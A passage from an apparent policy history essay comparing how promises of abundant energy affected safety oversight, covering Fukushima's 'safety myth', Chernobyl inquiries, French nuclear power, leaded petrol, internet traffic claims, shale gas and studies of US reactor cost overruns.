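This was an abundance campaign by any reasonable definition, but it did not start the Japanese programme. Yasuhiro Nakasone and other legislators had proposed the first funding for reactor research in early March 1954, before the public had heard of the *Lucky Dragon*. Japan has little coal or oil of its own, so reactors would have been attractive without any exhibition.

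In the 1960s and 1970s Japan's electric companies needed coastal sites for nuclear plants, and they and the government told fishing and farming communities that a serious accident could not happen. From 1974 new laws also subsidized towns that accepted a plant. The assurances grew into a belief in absolute safety, known in Japanese as *anzen shinwa*, the safety myth. As a result, anyone who proposed further protection had to explain why a supposedly perfectly safe plant needed it.

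On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about fourteen metres high then flooded most of the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. In December the Diet, Japan's parliament, set up a commission that was independent of the government and had the power to demand documents. Led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, it interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

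Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry of economy and industry, which promoted nuclear power. The ministry therefore had the dual mandate, to promote and to regulate, that the AEC itself had held. The commission found that the companies knew far more than the agency did and had used this to get rules postponed or softened. It called this regulatory capture, and the evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. In the early 1990s an official safety panel decided that reactors did not need to be able to withstand a long loss of all electric power, then asked the companies to write the justification.

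The agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government panel's forecast of earthquakes along the coast to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The ground beneath the reactors was 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method and built nothing in the meantime. According to the Diet commission, TEPCO had worried about such risks mainly because they might force it to stop reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits.

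TEPCO's own reform group went further in October 2012, writing that managers had held back from preparing for severe accidents because they feared that new equipment would alarm the towns around the plants, strengthen the opposition to nuclear power and help people suing the company. Companies seldom admit this, and TEPCO had a motive to do so because it needed permission to restart other reactors. Even so, the admission is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a promise made to win public consent later stopped a company from reducing a known danger. The abundance campaign had its effect indirectly, since the companies had promised safety in order to build plants that would make electricity plentiful.

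The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private body, described how the myth that nuclear plants were safe could survive under strict rules. In what its ten-year review calls "homework style" regulation, the regulator sets a task, the operator completes it, and passing then counts as proof that the plant is safe. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same complaint in 1979. The alternative is for the regulator to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the operator decide how to meet it, which requires continuing work from the operator.

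Japan had elections, a free press and courts, and people objected. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel that a huge tsunami had struck the Fukushima coast in the year 869 and asked why TEPCO's assessment ignored it. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric, reported that TEPCO was falsifying inspection records, and the authorities passed his name to the company. Residents sued over several plants, but in 1992 the Supreme Court told judges to consider only whether the official experts' review of a reactor was unreasonable, and most of the suits failed.

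The Diet created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and took responsibility for nuclear safety away from the economics ministry. The new body can apply new standards to old reactors, which its predecessor could not, and every plant had to pass a fresh review before it could run. Officials were now expected to renounce *anzen shinwa*, the "safety myth". Kitamura felt that the various inquiries' recommendations were incomplete because they stated principles without a clear way to put them into practice.

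### Hindsight, politics and the missing comparisons

All these inquiries began with an accident and worked backwards, so Dunn's memo and the 15.7-metre estimate stand out more now than they did at the time. Nobody has counted the similar memos about dangers that never materialised. Japan's Supreme Court considered this problem of hindsight in June 2022, when it ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The real tsunami was much larger than the forecast one and also came from other directions, so a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The court did not settle whether watertight rooms for the generators would have been enough.

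An inquiry into one failure also cannot show how often the same conditions occur without a disaster. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of about the same height. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly fifteen metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. The two plants had the same regulator, and their owners had made similar promises. France, which relied on reactors more heavily than any of the three countries, has had no such disaster and so no such inquiry.

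The investigators had interests of their own. In its first report, in September 1986, INSAG blamed the Chernobyl operators almost entirely, because Soviet delegates had said the operators broke a string of rules. Some of those rules did not exist. Nothing forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, for example, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western industry spokesmen also emphasized human error, since they had to persuade people at home that such an accident could not happen there. INSAG itself advises an agency with a duty to promote atomic energy, whose statute tells it "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to prosperity. INSAG deserves some credit for thoroughly revising its account six years later.

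Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, disputed the revised version's account of how the water was boiling before the explosion. Anatoly Dyatlov had been the plant's deputy chief engineer and had gone to prison for the accident, so he was hardly neutral, but he had been in the control room. INSAG still held that the operators had acted badly when they changed the test procedure on the spot. Shteynberg's commission, which worked for the regulator, concluded among other things that the regulator needed more power.

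In the English summary of the Fukushima report, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The official Japanese version does not put it this way. GEPR (2012), an energy policy site, objected that regulatory capture is not peculiar to Japan and that the Japanese borrowed the idea from English-speaking economists. The cultural explanation is convenient for other countries, but the US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) did not adopt it. Its committee agreed that a weak safety culture had contributed to the accident, and then examined the safety culture of American plants. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) reports that a separate private inquiry in Japan also traced the disaster to human failings.

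Secrecy and weak law account for most of what went wrong in the Soviet case. The weapons ministry hid the cause of the Leningrad accident from its own operators, and would probably have done so whatever the state was telling the public about the peaceful atom. In Japan, the law did not let the regulator impose new standards on old plants, and a legislature that had never heard of the safety myth could have left the same gap. But the companies had a reason to keep it open, because neighbours would have learned from each new standard for an old plant that the plant had not been as safe as the company said.

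## Comparisons with France, leaded petrol, telecommunications and shale gas

French reactors have run without a disaster, so France is a useful comparison with the three countries whose accidents led to inquiries. The American cases of leaded petrol, the internet boom and shale gas can help to show whether the same pattern occurs outside nuclear power. The questions for each case are what was promised, which rule was weakened or never existed, who held the evidence of harm, and what happened afterwards.

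### France

Pierre Messmer, the prime minister, announced the French programme on television on 6 March 1974, a few months after the oil embargo began. The state would order thirteen reactors of about 900 megawatts within two years, and more later. France had little oil or gas, so Messmer offered independence from foreign suppliers. The state electricity company, Électricité de France, encouraged households to heat their homes with electricity. Like Prentice's forecast, Messmer's promise included a number, a date and a power source, so people could check it.

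The state largely kept the promise. Électricité de France brought 58 pressurised water reactors into service over the next 25 years, and by the end of the 1980s nuclear plants supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity.

Outsiders had very little say. Parliament did not vote on the plan, which the government adopted on the advice of a committee of officials and industrialists. Licensing was based on a 1963 decree, and the safety inspectors worked inside the ministry of industry, which was also responsible for getting the reactors built. The inspectors got most of their technical advice from an institute within the French atomic energy commission. In February 1975 about 400 scientists urged the public to refuse the plants until it understood the risks. France had no equivalent of the American licensing hearing, where the scientists could have questioned the engineers under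 oath.

The official evidence in the 1986 dispute over the Chernobyl cloud came from one office in the health ministry, headed by the physician Pierre Pellerin, which measured radioactivity for the state. At the start of May it reported that levels had risen in France but were far too low to endanger health. On 6 May the ministry of agriculture falsely announced that French territory had been completely spared because of its distance from the accident. West Germany and Italy restricted the sale of some milk and leafy vegetables, while France restricted almost nothing.

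Many French people remember officials saying that the Chernobyl cloud had stopped at the border. Nobody has found an official who used those words, although a television forecast did show a stop sign at the border. Pellerin won libel cases over the phrase, but in 2006, in *Mamère v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights held that one of those convictions had violated a politician's freedom of expression. Thyroid patients brought a criminal complaint in 2001, and a Paris appeal court ended the case ten years later without a trial. Pellerin may have been right that the doses were small, but people had no way to check at the time, and later in 1986 a group of citizens founded their own radiation laboratory.

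The French parliament created an independent nuclear safety authority in June 2006, when a typical reactor was about twenty years old. Before then, the public had to rely on the engineers' own assurances about safety. The engineers may have policed themselves well, and a standard design made their work easier, so weak public oversight does not prove that safety was weak.

### Nuclear power as a national project

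Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009) compares the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of the United States and South Korea. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, defines these as "imagined forms of social life and social order" built around scientific and technological projects. According to Jasanoff and Kim, the state in the United States presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control. In South Korea the leading idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. They argue that this difference explains why the two countries responded so differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement.

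If they are right, the content of a promise affects how people can challenge it. American officials who promised containment gave critics a standard to hold them to, while a Korean who objected to a reactor could look like an opponent of the country's development. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines a later Korean example, the town of Buan, where between 2003 and 2005 residents were shut out of the decision about a nuclear waste repository and protested until the government gave up the site.

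A simpler explanation is that South Korea was a dictatorship until 1987 and its citizens had few ways to challenge anything the state built. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of a national idea from that of a form of government. France helps a little, because it was a democracy throughout and its programme resembled the Korean one more than the American one.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knock is an uneven explosion of the fuel that limits how tightly an engine can compress it, and higher compression gets more work out of each gallon. This discovery was the technical basis for a promise of abundance at a time when geologists expected American oil to run short. There was also a commercial motive, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease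 Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, estimated in 1923 that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

The companies began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Several scientists had warned them privately, and the Public Health Service had asked whether the product might seriously endanger health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924 five workers died within a week at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey after making the additive. Seven others had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

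General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let the company control the results and their timing. The bureau published its report four days after the Bayway deaths reached the front pages, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust accumulate.

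The surgeon general held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, two weeks after the companies voluntarily stopped sales. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon go perhaps 50 per cent further, and eventually 100 per cent if the engineers were right. He said it would be "an unheard-of blunder" to give it up because of fears, and that only proven facts should stop it. M. de M. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital that had treated the Bayway men, argued that the companies should withhold the product until somebody had shown it was not poisonous.

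These speakers were mainly arguing about who had to prove what, and nobody in the federal government had the authority to settle the question. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, pointed out that the surgeon general could neither forbid the product nor spend public money investigating it without an act of Congress, although the law would have helped him if petrol were a food. Henderson asked for legislation. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had told a meeting of safety engineers the month before that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government woke up to the danger. His warning was an early statement of the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge wrote about fifty-five years later.

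The conference asked for a committee of experts, and Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) reported eight months later in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*. They found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided it was properly regulated. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and warned that conditions might change if the fuel became common and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation must not lapse and recommended public funding for it. Companies resumed sales, and for about forty years hardly anybody without industry money studied the question.

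The industry paid for the research that did go on. Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl company's medical director, also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. At the 1925 conference he had reported finding lead in the excretions of men from Columbus, Ohio, whom he had picked because nobody had sold leaded petrol there. David Edsall of Harvard told him that finding lead in supposedly unexposed people meant something had gone wrong with the study. Kehoe later taught that lead in the body was natural and, below a threshold, harmless. His laboratory put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults, and doctors used it to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

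In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the earth, challenged Kehoe's idea of a normal lead level. He showed that ordinary levels were far above natural ones, so what Kehoe considered normal already included contamination. Members of Patterson's university board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to fire him.

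Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over fuel additives in 1970. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the agency's lead rule as newly hired staff. They write that the industry had been the main sponsor of health research and could forbid publication, so nearly all relevant studies favoured it. Cars were then emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. At the 1925 conference, Joseph Aub of Harvard had calculated that emissions would be 50,000 tons if every gallon contained lead, and had called that "a very serious question".

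In 1973 the companies again warned of scarcity, saying that removing lead would waste oil during the embargo and might close fifty refineries. Only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. A federal court upheld the rule in 1976. The share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and about 2000, though reductions in lead in food and paint also contributed. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points in all because of leaded petrol.

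The promise of longer mileage affected oversight here because Howard used it, in front of the officials concerned, to argue that the burden of proof lay on the critics. But the legal power was missing before the promise was made, and the prospect of profit would have been reason enough for the companies to fight. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces the warnings back to the 1920s and emphasises the pressure on officials and scientists to play down the hazard for the sake of the growing car and petrochemical industries. Howard's claim that there was no alternative was weak. Months after the conference, he wrote privately that blends of petrol with benzol, a coal product, stopped knock as well as Ethyl's or better. Benzol is itself poisonous, so this doesn't show that the country had a safe substitute ready. The average American car's mileage fell from about 15 miles to the gallon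 in 1949 to 13 in 1973, according to federal statistics, because manufacturers had used the better fuel for heavier and more powerful cars.

### Internet traffic

The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies into one another's markets. Its stated purpose was "to promote competition and reduce regulation" in order to lower prices, improve services and speed the use of new technology. Companies then laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, and many justified it to investors by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months.

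The claim entered the government's own publications in April 1998, when *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later, the report credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic and part of the telephone company WorldCom, and acknowledged that reliable statistics were hard to find. The press dropped this caution, and the Associated Press reported the doubling as something "the government said". The U.S. Information Agency reprinted extracts from the report for readers abroad in *Electronic Commerce* (1998), as it had once sent out exhibitions on the peaceful atom.

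The figure was poorly sourced. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) notes that one of the report's footnotes for it cited a telephone interview with someone at a market research firm. In *off-topic*, an email to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the other footnote to a software company's white paper, which took the figure from a UUNET executive. Odlyzko explained in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not internet traffic.

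Andrew Odlyzko was a mathematician at the research laboratory of AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom. In October 1998 he and a colleague published their own estimate of internet traffic, which they had to piece together from incomplete data. The National Science Foundation had paid for the main American network and measured its traffic until the end of 1994, but the private carriers that took over kept their figures private. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published detailed counts of long-distance telephone calls but nothing comparable for the internet.

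In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko first estimated traffic from home users. About 20 million accounts were online for 25 hours a month, receiving some 5,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a month in total. Because offices had more computers than homes, Coffman and Odlyzko at least doubled that figure. As a check, they took the 1,200 terabytes a month passing through the public exchange points where networks met and guessed that this was 30 per cent of all traffic, which gives 4,000. The margin of error was large, but similar calculations for earlier dates let them estimate that traffic had grown a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 combined and had since slowed to about doubling each year. They described the Commerce Department's rate as inaccurate.

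Anyone could have used arithmetic to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows sixteenfold in a year and about 17 millionfold in six years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applied this rate to the traffic at the end of 1994. By the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been drawing 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could handle at most 28,000. Yet Reed Hundt, who had chaired the FCC until 1997, wrote in a book published in 2000 that traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. The head of Level 3, a fibre company, repeated the claim to financial analysts that year.

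Share prices collapsed from 2000, and WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after its auditors uncovered a huge accounting fraud. Odlyzko estimated that companies had wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. He thought the traffic myth had helped to inflate the bubble, but cheap money and fraud also contributed heavily, and nobody can say how much smaller the losses would have been with accurate traffic figures.

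The traffic claim cannot have produced the 1996 Act, which came two years before the Commerce report, but it may have helped to keep later rules light. Margherio and colleagues wanted a "predictable, market-driven legal framework", and The IT Law Wiki quotes their conclusion that the digital economy needed "a new, much less restrictive approach to the setting of rules". There were decent arguments for lighter rules that did not depend on any traffic figure. The clearer failure was that no agency required carriers to disclose their traffic, or checked a number it was repeating. *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), a later article by Odlyzko, argues that the authorities expected to stop a bubble are often among the most gullible. Investors bore most of the losses, while customers got plentiful and cheap long-distance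 capacity, some of it from networks that had bankrupted the companies that built them.

### Shale gas

Hydraulic fracturing extracts gas from rock that does not let it flow. A company pumps water, sand and chemicals down a well hard enough to crack the rock, and the sand keeps the cracks open. Combined with wells that run sideways along the rock layer, fracturing made American shale productive. In January 2012 President Obama told Congress that the country had enough natural gas to last nearly a hundred years.

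By then federal law had exempted most fracturing from its drinking-water rules for more than six years. The exemption followed a dispute over Alabama wells in the 1990s. The Safe Drinking Water Act sets conditions on where and how companies build wells that inject fluids underground. The EPA did not think this covered fracturing, because the purpose of a gas well is to extract gas. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, a local group, challenged that view in 1994 over wells in coal beds, and a federal court ruled in its favour in 1997 (EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing*).

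The ruling opened the way to similar claims in other states. The EPA studied the coal-bed wells and reported in 2004 that the risk was small except where companies used diesel fuel, and that national rules were unnecessary. Weston Wilson, an EPA engineer, complained to Congress that the study was unsound and that most of its outside reviewers had ties to the industry. Section 322 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 109–58* (2005)) excluded fracturing from the definition of underground injection, unless the fluid contains diesel. Congress wanted to remove the legal uncertainty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues*. The next section of the Act exempted the industry from storm-water rules (Congressional Research Service's *Key Environmental Issues in the Energy Policy Act of 2005*).

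Legislators in 2005 were worried about a shortage. Gas was expensive, shale supplied little of it, and companies were planning terminals to import it. Critics call section 322 the Halliburton loophole, after the oil services company that Vice President Dick Cheney had run until 2000. Lobbying and real confusion in the law are together enough to explain the exemption. The promise of a century of gas came later and helped its supporters defend the exemption. Bills to repeal it, beginning in 2009, failed. In 2015 the Interior Department issued rules for wells on federal land that required sound construction, careful handling of waste fluid and disclosure of chemicals. Larkin and Loris (2020) argue that the department had no power to do this because Congress had left the regulation of fracturing to the states in 2005. A federal judge in Wyoming ruled in 2016 that the department had exceeded its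 authority, and the next administration withdrew the rules.

The promise of abundant shale gas came closer to the truth than most such promises. American gas production roughly doubled between 2005 and the early 2020s, and the country became a net exporter of gas in 2017. The average wholesale price fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2005 to less than $3 in 2019.

The findings on water are mixed. In 2011 researchers at Duke University measured methane in drinking-water wells in Pennsylvania and New York. They found much higher levels near active gas wells, but no trace of fracturing fluid. Some of the same researchers later attributed several such cases to faulty cement and casing, which can leak whether or not a company fractures the rock. In an early draft of its national assessment, the EPA reported no sign of widespread, systemic effects on drinking water. The agency's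 science advisers said the data could not support this, and the final version, published in December 2016, left it out. The EPA concluded that fracturing can affect drinking water in some circumstances, such as spills, badly built wells and injection straight into shallow aquifers, but that it had too little data to say how often.

The exemption partly caused the lack of data. Federal permits would have created federal records of each well, and investigators seldom had measurements of the water from before the drilling. Even the diesel exception had little effect at first. House Democrats reported in 2011 that they could find no company that had obtained a permit, though companies had injected more than 30 million gallons of fluids containing diesel since 2005. The EPA issued its final guidance on such permits in 2014. The exemption weakened federal oversight, but states still regulated drilling,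 some of them strictly, and New York decided in 2014 to ban high-volume fracturing.

### Kept promises and weak oversight

France and shale gas show that a promise of abundant energy can come true while oversight is weak. This is hard to see in the American nuclear programme, where the cheap power never came. French households got their electricity and American households got their gas, but this did not give outsiders the means to check the builders' safety assurances, and it removed one reason to demand those means. Someone who judged these campaigns only by whether they delivered the energy would miss the weak oversight.

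The four mechanisms that might connect a promise to weak oversight fit different cases:

| Mechanism | Best fit | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Promises become requirements that rivals must match | Internet traffic | The 1996 Act came before the claim |
| Policy monopoly | France, and South Korea before democracy | In France the monopoly outlasted the bad publicity of 1986 by twenty years |
| Regulatory capture | Leaded petrol, shale gas | The surgeon general had no power over petrol to capture, and the 1997 ruling had left a real legal muddle |
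| Collingridge dilemma | Leaded petrol, shale gas | Once the EPA had the legal power, it cut lead quickly and at modest cost |

In telecommunications and shale gas, the claims about the internet and the boasts about shale came after the law had changed, which suggests that they did not cause the change. Leaded petrol is the only case with a transcript of someone promising officials abundance as a reason not to act. In France, the state was responsible for both Messmer's nuclear plan and the limited rules around it, and had kept nuclear decisions to itself since the 1940s.

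In all four cases, the state or industry controlled the evidence. Pellerin's office, Kehoe's laboratory, UUNET and the drilling companies each held measurements that the public needed, and outsiders had to produce their own before anyone could challenge the official account. Patterson and Odlyzko did this with little more than careful method. Controlling the evidence does not require a promise of abundance, though, since tobacco companies managed something similar without one.

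These are five cases, counting South Korea, and two of them concern the same technology. Historians have written about them because a bold promise was followed by an argument, so a promise that led to strict rules and no scandal would be unlikely to appear on such a list. American aviation might be an example. In the 1920s its promoters promised to transform travel, and they asked for federal safety regulation because frightened passengers would not fly. Congress granted it in 1926.

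## Cost studies and the charge that oversight itself prevented abundance

Many supporters of nuclear power draw the opposite lesson from its history in America. They think the promise of cheap electricity was roughly sound and the reaction against it did the damage. In their account, regulators, courts and protesters added rules until utilities could no longer afford reactors, and the country burned coal instead. Coal smoke has killed far more Americans than reactor accidents have, so on this view the extra oversight led to more deaths as well as greater expense.

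The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a more general form of the argument to a large audience in *Abundance* (2025). They argue that American liberals spent decades writing rules to stop governments and businesses from doing harm, and that the same rules now stop people from building homes, railways and clean power. One of the laws they discuss is the National Environmental Policy Act, which the Calvert Cliffs plaintiffs used against the AEC. The book covers much more than reactors, but reactors are a good test of its claim because researchers have cost records for hundreds of them.

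*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) makes a good case that oversight held back nuclear power. Roger Pielke, a policy scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff in which federal guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new guides to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

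### How researchers measure the cost of a reactor

Most of these figures are overnight costs, or what a plant would cost if the builders finished it in a single night and no interest built up on the loans. Leaving out interest lets researchers compare a plant financed at 4 per cent with one financed at 12. They also divide the cost by the plant's capacity to get dollars per kilowatt and adjust for inflation.

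Overnight cost leaves out much of the cost of delay. Suppose a utility pays $5 billion in construction bills, spread evenly over the work, and borrows the money at 10 per cent. It owes about $6.4 billion at the end if the work takes five years and about $11.1 billion if it takes fifteen, but the overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases.

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the largest collection of overnight costs up to then, covering 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for cheaper nuclear power. According to the institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the American cost increase was an outlier, most other countries had smaller increases,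 and costs fell in South Korea. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Pielke reports from their data that South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, and a pair begun in 1997 cost $1,690. A single state-owned company built one standard design repeatedly, while in the United States several manufacturers sold dozens of different designs to many utilities.

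Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to nearly every step of the analysis by Lovering and her colleagues. They argued that a study of such slow projects should not ignore interest. The French figures came from an official audit that had left out €10 billion of engineering and labour costs and reduced the interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. With those costs and the full interest included, the French programme cost €106 billion, not the €73 billion used in the study. The early American reactors, which seemed to show falling costs, were small demonstration plants or the fixed-price plants of the 1960s. Without them, only South Korea's costs fell, and those figures came from the company that built the reactors and were not independently audited.

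The critics have the stronger case on the general trend, since costs rose almost everywhere after 1970. But they also accept that each country's trend depended on its own institutions, and the over-regulation argument rests mostly on that point. Their complaint about access to the data is out of date, because the Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download.

The fixed-price plants also weaken the claim that nuclear power was cheap until the rules arrived. The manufacturers sold those plants at a loss, so if the data record what the utilities paid, the low prices of the 1960s understate what the plants cost to build.

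Costs have since fallen in China too. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, estimate that costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. The researchers attribute this mostly to Chinese-made parts, some of which cost half as much as imports, and partly to stable rules, though China did adopt more advanced safety features after Fukushima. As with South Korea, no one outside the industry has checked most of the figures.

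France is a hard case for the over-regulation argument because its costs rose even though its builders worked for a single state company and faced no American-style hearings. In a correction, Liu and colleagues report that French auditors put the cost of recent French reactors at more than $10,000 per kilowatt. Pielke's figure for Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors a Georgia utility finished in 2023 and 2024, is about $10,800. France created its independent regulator in 2006, so stricter oversight may explain some of the recent cost, but not the earlier doubling of costs.

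### What made American reactors expensive

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful accounting for the United States. The researchers began with 107 plants and calculated a learning rate, which is the percentage by which costs fall each time the total capacity built doubles. Planners usually assume a rate of between 1 and 10 per cent for reactors. The American rate was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. The researchers also looked separately at the four most widely built standard designs, in case a changing mix of designs had hidden some learning. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

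They then split the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Pielke cites this figure as evidence against the regulators. The compilers of the cost data did blame multiplying rules, constant redesign and managers' preoccupation with inspections, but they also blamed builders for starting work before the engineering was far enough along. The 72 per cent covers the increase in all indirect costs, and regulators caused only some of it.

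Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one part of the plant, the containment building, to separate the causes. Its design did not change between 1976 and 1987, but workers came to install 40 per cent less steel and half as much concrete per hour. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by about 14 per cent over the study period. Interviews with craft workers suggested that they were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or different crews' schedules clashed. At recent projects, workers have placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost estimates assume.

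The researchers attributed about 30 per cent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and development, mostly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40 per cent came from a decline in performance that no rule directly required. If the cost of such a building had risen from $100 million to $200 million, removing the interference would have reduced it to about $170 million.

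The 30 per cent applies only to this building, though people often quote it as though it applied to the whole plant. The building's direct costs were 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's total, and the safety share elsewhere could be higher or lower. The figure probably understates safety's role even in this building, because the researchers counted the thicker new shell as research and development. Westinghouse made the shell thicker because it wanted natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps or operators.

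Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two models of an American reactor entering service in 1987, one based on the typical plant and the other on the best-run ones. The typical plant took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion before interest, while the well-run one took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion. With interest, the cost gap was $1.31 billion. They attributed 41 per cent of it to the design and management team, 26 per cent to construction subcontractors, 22 per cent to the regulator and 11 per cent to equipment suppliers.

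These shares depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the researchers blamed the regulator for all the rework caused by unfinished designs, which is harsh on the NRC. A bigger limitation works in the NRC's favor: both plants were built under the same rules, so the cheaper plant's cost already includes anything those rules added to every reactor. The study is therefore good evidence that management made a large difference under one regulator, but weak evidence of how much the regulator cost the country.

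### Orders before and after Three Mile Island

If the reaction to the accident killed the industry, orders should have collapsed after March 1979. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists them by year:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
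| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. By the time of the accident, utilities had cancelled 53 of the 124 orders they would abandon by 2003, close to the 40 per cent that Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated. Koomey writes on his website that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

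He and Nathan Hultman name several linked causes and consider slower growth in electricity demand one of the most important. Electricity use grew about 7 per cent a year until the oil shock of 1973, and utilities ordered plants as if that would continue. Growth then dropped to about 3 per cent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. They had little reason to order reactors and some reason to slow down the ones they were building. Interest rates of around 20 per cent at the end of the decade made matters worse.

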